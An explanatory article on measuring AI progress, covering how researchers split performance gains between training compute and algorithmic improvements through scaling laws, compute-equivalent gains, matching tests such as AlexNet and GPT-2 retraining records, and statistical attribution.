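# Separating algorithmic progress from compute-driven progress in AI

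## What the two categories are and why they are separated

Language models, image generators and other modern AI systems learn from examples. In a process called training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on the examples. Developers can improve the next model in two broad ways. They can perform more arithmetic in training, which takes more chips, electricity and money, or they can get more out of the same arithmetic with a better design, training procedure or data. People who measure and forecast AI progress attribute the gains from more arithmetic to "compute" and the rest to "algorithmic progress".

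Researchers separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute because the two have different limits. A lab has to pay for compute on every run, and compute depends on chips that outsiders can count and governments can restrict. A method costs little to reuse once somebody has found it, and it spreads to other labs. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that if methods improve quickly and rivals can copy them, a second lab catches up soon after the first lab's breakthrough. Some time later, much smaller groups can afford to train a model that only the leaders could build before.

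### Terms from model training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run that produces a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 chips running for 14.8 days, according to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*.

That run was pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its error is measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, uses tools and reasons through problems. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities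 can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that the extra training for such techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. That share has since grown with the training of reasoning models.

Running the finished model to answer a question takes further operations, called inference compute. Labs also use experimental compute for trial runs and research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes training, experimental and inference compute because a shortage of each could hold back AI research in a different way. "Compute" on its own usually means training compute.

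A low loss does not guarantee a useful model, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. One common benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects.

The link between compute and error is regular enough to write down. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to predict the loss of another run from its size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

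L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and the data become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling both N and D quadruples it. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the rule implies about 300 billion tokens of training text.

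The constants in the formula are specific to one way of building and training a model. With a different method, the same compute produces a different loss. Researchers who study algorithmic progress try to measure this difference.

### The broad and the narrow sense of "algorithmic"

In this field, algorithmic progress means the part of a performance gain that more training compute does not explain. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Both measures are residuals, so each combines the effects of everything the researcher did not measure separately.

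In the narrower sense, algorithmic progress means only new methods, such as a new architecture (the internal layout of a model) or a new optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the parameters). It excludes better training data, such as cleaner text or a large set of practice problems bought from a contractor.

Much of the dispute about how fast algorithms improve arises because people, including careful researchers, switch between these two senses. Epoch AI's summary of the study by Ho and colleagues introduces algorithmic progress as "better model architectures, optimizers, and other algorithmic innovations", and later credits a share of past gains to "novel algorithms". But Ho and colleagues measured a time trend by letting the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the calendar year. The trend therefore included anything that helped later models do better with the same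 N and D, whether a clever optimiser or a better selection of web pages. In its newsletter essay, Epoch AI now prefers "software progress" and calls the older term "a bit of a misnomer", because better data may account for most of the gain.

The choice of word matters because the residual contains different kinds of things. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls it unnatural to count bought data, or training tasks built by hand on a large scale, as algorithmic. A lab can accumulate these by spending money, as it does with chips, and they can't be reduced to a few ideas or a small amount of code. Someone who hears that "algorithms improve several times over each year" and pictures a stream of discoveries may therefore misunderstand where the improvement comes from, even if the number is right. By convention, "algorithmic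 progress" covers the whole residual, so "new methods" is the safer phrase for the narrow sense.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers measure an improvement by the compute it saves. Davidson and colleagues set out this measure for post-training techniques, but it works for any change of method. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same amount of compute, C, for each, and record both scores. They then estimate the compute, C′, that the old method would need to reach the new method's higher score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio C′/C. Each method has to make the best use of its compute, because a badly tuned old model would exaggerate the gain. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and a CEG can be interpreted only if both the reference algorithm and the test are known.

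Suppose a lab trains its new model with 4 times the compute of its previous one. It also uses a new recipe that needs a third as much compute as the old recipe for the same result, so the recipe's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, so it has risen by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. With the old recipe, the lab would have needed 12 times its earlier compute to build an equally good model.

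In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied the two kinds of progress together for the field as a whole. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and over the same period the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 25-fold. The product is 7.5 million. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, with good reason, because it applies an efficiency gain from one image-recognition task to runs that trained very different systems, including programs that play Go and the video game Dota.

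The multiplication is valid only if the recipe's gain of 3, which the lab measured at the smaller budget, also holds at the larger one. If the old recipe needs 5 times the compute to match the new one at the larger budget, effective compute has risen 20 times; if it needs only twice as much, effective compute has risen 8 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-independent when its CEG is the same at every amount of training compute. Such an improvement is also called scale-invariant, and one whose CEG varies is scale-dependent. On a chart with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, a scale-invariant recipe shifts the whole line left by a fixed distance, so the old and new lines are parallel.

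*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition in economic terms as a requirement that algorithmic efficiency and training compute affect capability only through their product. The paper relies on this condition in its calculations but notes evidence that it fails for pretraining.

When the lines are not parallel, "how much better" is ambiguous. If we compare the methods of 2020 and 2024, it can mean how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the 2024 results, or how much less compute the 2024 methods would need to match the 2020 results. The two factors are the same if the gain is scale-invariant. Otherwise they can differ, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) says that people often conflate them.

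A similar problem arises when someone multiplies together the separate gains from several improvements in a recipe. This assumes the gains are independent, but *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* points out that a change to one part of a model may help less once another part has changed.

In the literature on measuring progress, "effective compute" almost always means what it does in the 4 × 3 example. Tadepalli instead uses the term for the amount of research labour that AI systems can supply when they run on a given stock of chips.

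### Spending, chips and operations

Training compute is a count of operations, so a bigger budget and cheaper chips both count as compute growth, not algorithmic progress. The lab in the example might have quadrupled its compute by doubling its budget while the number of operations per dollar also doubled. Redwood Research estimates that spending rises about 2.6 times a year and operations per dollar about 1.35 times, which together multiply training compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

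People confuse the two categories because they often describe progress in dollars or chip-hours. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DawnBench, in which entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They found that the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell by a factor of 10, and over a longer period. Faster chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware all help to lower the cost in dollars, and we can't tell from that cost alone how much each contributed.

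OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. The later H100 reaches 989 trillion. On the same number of H100s, running at the same fraction of peak speed, the training would take less than two days instead of two weeks. The algorithm and the training compute, 3.14 × 10²³ operations, would be unchanged.

Chip utilization is harder to assign to either category. A chip performs no operations while it waits for data, so shortening the wait saves chip-hours without changing the FLOP count. Lower-precision number formats have a similar effect because chips process them faster. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that, in the roughly four years after GPT-3, the chip-hours needed to train a model of that level fell more than 400-fold and the operations fell 170-fold, with wide error bars on both. The difference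 comes from this kind of engineering, which is skilled software work but is not counted in a CEG measured in FLOP.

### Accounting, causation and forecasting

People bring three different questions to the split, and they often take an answer to one as an answer to another.

The accounting question is how much of a past gain to attribute to each input. In the example, the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The factor of 4 accounts for 56% of the logarithm of 12, and the factor of 3 for the other 44%. Statistical studies divide the gains of real models in the same way. Benchmark performance rose by 2.5 points on a log-odds scale from Meta's LLaMA-2-70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 0.7 points of that rise to algorithmic progress that developers shared, and the rest to scaling, each firm's own methods and effects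 specific to individual models. These figures describe gains made while the inputs were changing together.

The 56/44 split doesn't show what caused the progress, because that depends on what would have happened without the extra compute. If a researcher at the lab worked out the new recipe on paper, and it works equally well at any size, the lab would still have had its gain of 3 without the extra compute. If the lab instead found the recipe only through compute-heavy trial runs, and it does nothing for a model at the old budget, the lab would have gained nothing without the extra compute. Both cases are recorded as 4 times 3, so the split can't distinguish between them.

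It is hard to tell such cases apart using records of past models, because compute and methods improved over the same years. Epoch AI's summary lists this among the limits of the study by Ho and colleagues. For example, as the newsletter essay notes, nobody can learn from the record how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute but only the techniques of its day. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this steady growth, more than the discovery of new methods, may have set the pace of measured algorithmic progress.

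Forecasters can't predict what happens if compute stops growing just by dropping the 4 for compute and keeping the 3 for algorithms each year, because algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers some support for expecting algorithmic gains to continue. It concludes from experiments with small language models that hardware limits would slow progress without preventing every gain from better algorithms. But small models are weak evidence about the largest ones, and even a correct causal account of past progress would not show what happens next. A lab that made its last discovery without much compute might have no more such ideas, while a lab that needed heavy compute for every past discovery could still make more, because a large fixed stock of chips allows many experiments.

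The forecast also depends on which kind of compute stops growing. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, but the compute in that model is inference compute, which runs the automated researchers. The model does not cover a shortage of training or experimental compute, so a favourable result does not show whether new methods would keep producing gains if training runs stayed the same size.

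## Measuring progress by matching an old score with less compute

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on how an old method would perform with more compute, possibly more than anyone has given it. Researchers can avoid extrapolating by comparing only training runs that took place. They choose a score that an old model reached, find or retrain later models that reach the same score, and divide the old model's training compute by the least compute that any of the later models used.

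### AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown ran this test on AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. For most of the later designs, they used public code to train the model and counted the passes through the photographs (epochs) it needed to match AlexNet. They then calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs.

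AlexNet trained for 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, matched its score after 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. It needed about 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per image, which makes 44 times less compute. The compute needed to reach AlexNet's score therefore halved roughly every 16 months over seven years. GoogLeNet, an earlier ImageNet winner, saved compute only by training for fewer epochs. It needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times more operations per image, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall.

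The factor of 44 also depends on choices that have little to do with the designs. AlexNet was already at 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30. Many of the newer models crossed the target at exactly epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the size of the training steps. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

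The rate was similar for a harder target, 92.9% accuracy, where the compute needed halved every 17 months. It did not apply to other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed quality fell 61-fold in only three years. The 16-month figure is a historical result for image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

### Holding compute fixed instead

VGG-11, another image classifier in the study, reached a final accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 79.0% for AlexNet. But it needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by the matching test it was a step backwards.

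The mirror test fixes the amount of compute and measures how far the score rises, which would give VGG-11 the credit it deserves. On a chart of score against compute, the matching test measures the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the mirror test measures the vertical distance. A large rise in score corresponds to only a little extra compute where the old curve is steep, but a tiny rise can correspond to an enormous amount where the curve is nearly flat.

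Suppose an old method levels off at 88% accuracy however much compute it gets. At a given budget, it scores 86% and a new method scores 90%, so the mirror test gives a gain of 4 points. If the new method can reach 86% with half the compute, the matching test gives a factor of 2. The CEG doesn't exist, because no amount of compute takes the old method to 90%.

The choice of target can therefore decide the result, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* argues in criticizing Hernandez and Brown. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, early models may be unable to reach it at all, and algorithms then seem to explain almost everything. Hernandez and Brown also thought their 44-fold estimate might be a serious underestimate, because the test starts only once somebody has reached the target and so leaves out whatever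 made AlexNet possible. They guessed that a 2013 method for learning Atari games, if scaled up, could have needed 1,000 times more compute, or even more, to play Go as well as AlphaGo.

Equal gains in score, however, are not equally hard to achieve. A five-point gain from 89% to 94% removes a little under half of a model's errors, while one from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all of them. A twofold reduction in compute at least always means using half as much, whatever score is being matched.

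### Both tests on one scale of capability

A single benchmark is of little use over many years, since recent models all score near the top and early ones near the bottom. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. (Ho also led the 2024 study of language models.) They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

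score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores produced one capability number per model, such as 1.60 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

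To find how much of this came from something other than training compute, they used a second formula:

C_m = k log F_m + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms, broadly defined to include data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta used the same recipe at several sizes in each generation, so differences in capability within a generation should reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. With this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

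That increase of about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute is the result of the mirror test. To get the result of the matching test, we divide the increase by the slope and take the exponential. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

I would not rely on the estimate of 6. Ho and colleagues don't rely on it either, and give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

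Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, k, which was estimated from only twelve models. LLaMA 2's slope of 0.20 implies that the compute needed to match an old score falls fourfold each year, while LLaMA 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a twentyfold fall. The fixed-compute figure ranges only from 0.1 to 0.5 units, because calculating it doesn't require dividing by k and then taking an exponential. The formula also assumes that a given gain corresponds to the same factor of compute at every scale, but there wasn't enough data to test this.

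As a check, they compared models directly. To compare models of similar capability, they used bands 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band and fitted a line through the later ones that set new records for low compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They also compared models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference amount. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The two medians are consistent, because at a slope of 0.168 units per natural-log unit of compute, a rise of 0.4 units would otherwise take about 11 times the compute. But they come from the same models and scores, so they don't confirm each other independently.

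Ho and colleagues trust these direct comparisons less than the sixfold estimate, and one of their examples shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That difference mostly reflects the two companies' different training recipes. Treating it as one month's progress would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

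### Catching up and moving the frontier

The matching test measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how far improved methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. We can use catch-up progress to estimate how soon smaller developers can follow the leaders, but frontier progress matters more for predicting what the leaders will do next.

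The highest prominent estimate of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached the score with record-low compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement gives 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

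The results behind these two numbers vary widely. The yearly fall is about 2-fold at an index score of 50 and about 30,000-fold at 45. After considering other studies, the author estimates an overall fall of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is one of several things that could push such an estimate up. The small model benefits from the larger model's training compute, but that compute isn't included in the small model's total. MIRI's analysis deliberately includes distilled models because followers can learn from leaders' models. That is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but a lab at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, and when they put them back, their estimate was about 5-fold instead of 6-fold. This is only mildly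 reassuring, because labs often don't disclose distillation and some of the remaining models may have used it too.

Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, or let test questions slip into the training data. Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by comparing benchmarks on which the big labs publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published results, a gap small enough to be chance. Reasoning models are another problem because they reach high scores partly by using more inference compute. In one of the MIRI analysis's comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and beat it. But the newer model wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

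The results also depend on how the trend lines are drawn. The method picks out the model that used the least compute at each score, so a compute estimate that is too low can set the trend. A couple of bad estimates led an early version of the analysis to give rates such as 200-fold. The trend can also be distorted at the start of the line if the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass index scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models that probably used less compute had already passed at least the lowest of these.

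One commenter argued that two compute-heavy models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still considered the method unreliable, but agreed that 3-fold a year, the figure from the 2024 study of pretraining, was too low for catch-up. When asked to forecast how much the compute needed to reach one high index score would fall over the next year, the commenter gave a central guess that implied about 13-fold, compared with the author's 20-fold. The evidence that catch-up is well above 3-fold a year is therefore fairly good, but it only weakly supports the specific figure of 60.

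Matching an old score with less compute doesn't measure the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier or show what caused the savings. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects that many of the more efficient methods might never have been found if compute had stayed expensive.

### The GPT-2 retraining record

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has become a popular target for matching tests because people can now retrain it on a single machine. Cunningham and colleagues state in a footnote that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They attribute the whole fall to algorithmic progress and cite no source for the number.

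The best-documented record suggests a different interpretation. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of nanochat, a small program he maintains for training language models, with the original run. The chip-hours and ratios below follow from Karpathy's figures.

| | OpenAI, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | |
| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | 55 |
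| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221 |
| Price per chip-hour | $8 | about $3 | 2.7 |
| Total cost | about $43,000 | about $73 | about 590 |

By 5 February, the record training time on the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* had fallen to 2.76 hours. This was 61 times faster than the original and, at the same hourly price, about 650 times cheaper. A factor of 700 is therefore close to the drop in cost on this record but far from the drop in training time. If 700 is a cost figure, it includes the effects of faster chips and cheaper rental. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* lists better hardware among the causes, along with software, algorithms and data. Karpathy's target is an average score over 22 tests, not GPT-2's loss.

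Even a true 700-fold fall in hours would be a CEG only if the hardware had stayed the same. The H100's peak speed is about eight times that of the TPU v3, which reaches roughly 123 trillion operations a second. If the chips differed by the same factor in practice, a rough correction for hardware would shrink the 221-fold fall in chip-hours to about 28-fold. Over seven years, that is about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for a 700-fold fall. The 28-fold figure would still include any gain from using the chips more fully.

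Comparisons on the same hardware avoid most of this problem. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports that Karpathy needed 24 hours to reproduce GPT-2 on a machine with eight H100s in 2024. In January 2026, he needed 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine, an eightfold speedup in under two years, although the two projects did not use exactly the same target.

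A public contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 sets a fixed target, a loss of 3.28. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026. By changing the training code, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year. Some of that speedup may come from code that keeps the chips busier. The model has only 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training at this size probably looks very different from training a model with more than 100 billion.

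## Splitting past gains statistically between compute and everything else

A matching test can use only the few models that happen to reach the chosen score. Researchers can instead fit a single formula to every model whose size, training data and release date they know. The formula predicts a model's performance from these three factors. Any improvement over time with size and data held fixed counts as algorithmic progress.

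### A scaling law that includes the date

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

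If β′ is 0.9, for example, a model trained one year later learns as much from each token as the earlier model would have learned from e^0.9, or about 2.5, tokens. Putting both quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α × α′, and β_year is β × β′.

Each model's loss, parameter count, number of training tokens and date are known. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by choosing values for the other quantities that bring the predicted losses closest to the real ones. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, A and B differ between test texts, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all. They set E to zero because they could not estimate it well from their data.

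The data were over 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers have long used to evaluate language models. Ho and colleagues used at most three models from each paper so that no single paper would dominate.

In the first version of the paper, the fitted values of β_year and β were 0.036 and 0.040, so effective data grew at a rate of 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year. Effective parameters grew at only 0.004/0.068 = 0.06. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates sum to 0.96, and effective compute doubled every 8.7 months with no change in physical compute. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months. The usual summary is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a fall of nearly threefold a year.

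This total is more reliable than its two parts. Neither part's yearly rate was statistically distinguishable from zero, because resamples that raised one tended to lower the other. Anson Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters.

The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is wider even though a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one. Between the two versions, they corrected some errors in the data and also changed what the interval covers. The first interval came from their preferred formula alone, while the second pools the results of many formulas, so it includes uncertainty about which formula is right. In the NeurIPS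 version, the preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

The wider interval is the better one to quote. It runs from halving every 22 months, a 1.5-fold fall in a year, to halving every 2 months, a 64-fold fall. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

### The 22,000-fold gain

People often quote the study for the claim that better algorithms were worth 22,000 times more compute. That figure covers 2014 to 2023. The data begin in 2012, but the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. The NeurIPS version's pooled estimate is a doubling time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 doublings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. With the doubling time rounded to 8 months, the gain would be about 12,000 times over nine years and about 93,000 times over all eleven years of the data.

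Such a long extrapolation magnifies any error in the rate. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 22 months gives only a 30-fold gain, and a halving time of 2 months gives an absurd gain of more than 10¹⁶-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data.

They compared the 22,000 with a roughly million-fold growth in physical compute and concluded that compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share from those two numbers is 58%. The million is also a generous rounding, because it assumes a doubling every six months, which gives about 260,000 in nine years and reaches a million only in the tenth. Using 260,000 lowers compute's share to 56%.

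### Dividing a gain that needs both inputs

Logarithms divide effective compute neatly because its two factors multiply. Test scores don't usually work this way. Suppose a developer can change the method, the compute or both, with these results:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 40 | 50 |
| More compute | 60 | 85 |

The two changes together add 45 points. If we add the compute first, it adds 20 points and the new method adds 25. If we change the method first, it adds 10 points and the compute adds 35. The credit each change gets depends on the order, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order.

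Shapley attribution, a technique from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, averages each input's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be made. Compute gets (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 points and the method gets (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5. On their own, the changes add 20 and 10 points, and the other 15 appear only when the developer makes both. Averaging gives each input half of those 15. This is a reasonable convention because it treats the inputs alike, but no experiment could show that it is the true division.

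A Shapley share therefore doesn't measure how much the score would drop without one of the inputs. Without the extra compute, the final score would drop from 85 to 50, a loss of 35 points. Without the new method, it would drop to 60, a loss of 25. The two losses add up to 60 points, although the whole gain was 45.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) split gains this way before the language study adopted the method, fitting a similar formula to about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. The formula treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data, both of which can grow with the year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This range includes the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found by matching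 AlexNet. Epoch AI's summary attributes about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

These shares depend heavily on which two models are compared. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a later classifier, but with 25% of the improvement between ResNeXt-101 and the still later BiT-L.

The language study attributed a smaller share of the gains to algorithms, between 5% and 40%. In its NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms accounted for 24% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but only 5% of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-2. They think the share fell mainly because developers began to increase compute much faster, and they found no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly after 2018. The share can therefore fall even if algorithms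 improve at a steady or rising rate.

Another reason not to treat the shares as measurements is that the calculation requires a score for every combination of old and new inputs, including combinations that nobody trained, such as a 2012 method at the scale of GPT-3. The fitted formula supplies the missing scores, so any error in it carries over into the shares.

### What the residual contains

Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a year, and extra machinery and extra hours of work each account for one percentage point. Economists call the remaining point the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, and often treat it as technological progress. But it also includes any error in measuring output and, if labor was measured only in hours, the effect of better-educated workers.

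The AI residual has an extra weakness because Ho and colleagues had to estimate the weights of parameters and data from the same records that produced it. Economists can estimate the weights of labour and capital from wages and profits, which they observe separately. If Ho and colleagues gave scale too little weight, they would attribute the rest of its effect to the passage of time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides what people call algorithmic progress in language models into five groups. Only some of them belong in a residual calculated from pretraining loss and operation counts.

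| Kind of improvement | Examples | In the 2024 residual? |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Architectures, optimisers | Yes |
| Longer context | Ways to process more text at once | Yes, where it lowers the loss |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | Code that keeps chips busy, lower-precision numbers | Mostly no; it saves time and money |
| Data | Filtered, expert-written or AI-generated text | Yes, where it lowers the loss |
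| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | No |

Byrnes estimates that improvements to core methods have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and 2 for tricks that the research he relies on did not cover. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he wrote the post quickly, so his numbers are best read as informed guesses. His list of improvements is useful even if the numbers are wrong.

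The second group may be large. In a rough calculation, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context could have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the progress they measured. Longer context also requires more compute, so how much of this gain counts as algorithmic is debatable.

Changes in testing can also enter the residual, even when models haven't generally improved. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity (e^L, another way to express the loss) on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10% a year, so this change in training text had the same effect as more than three years of progress. To check for such effects, they refitted the formula using only models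 trained on the training portion of the test collections. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months from the full data. This makes it less likely that a shift in training text produced the whole trend, but it doesn't rule out other changes in how researchers tested their models.

A residual measured in operations should exclude hardware-specific work, but informal estimates can include it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, and he included more efficient use of hardware. Byrnes suspects double-counting. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that connecting them cuts this to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. Anyone who records their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as added compute has counted the same operations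 twice.

Byrnes applies his inventory to nanochat, the program that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. He suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for data, which multiply to 600. His hardware factor looks too low, because cheaper chip-hours and faster chips together account for a factor of about 21. That would leave a factor of only about 28 for the other three groups, instead of the 100 he divides among them. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows that his account is possible but doesn't test it.

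### Separating the effect of time from the effect of compute

The fit can divide progress between the passage of time and scale only if the two did not move in lockstep. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they moved closely together. For example, if we ignore parameter count, and the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.10 a year while training data grows e-fold (about 2.7 times) every year, then β + β_year must equal 0.10, but we cannot tell from the record how to divide that sum.

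If β is 0.04, β_year is 0.06. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β = 1.5, so the data needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, each year. If β is 0.08, β_year is 0.02, and the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.3 each year, but this pair of values fits just as well as the first.

The split is easier to estimate from real records because developers train models of many sizes in the same year. Comparing those models makes it possible to estimate the effect of scale separately, but only if the larger and smaller ones used equally good methods.

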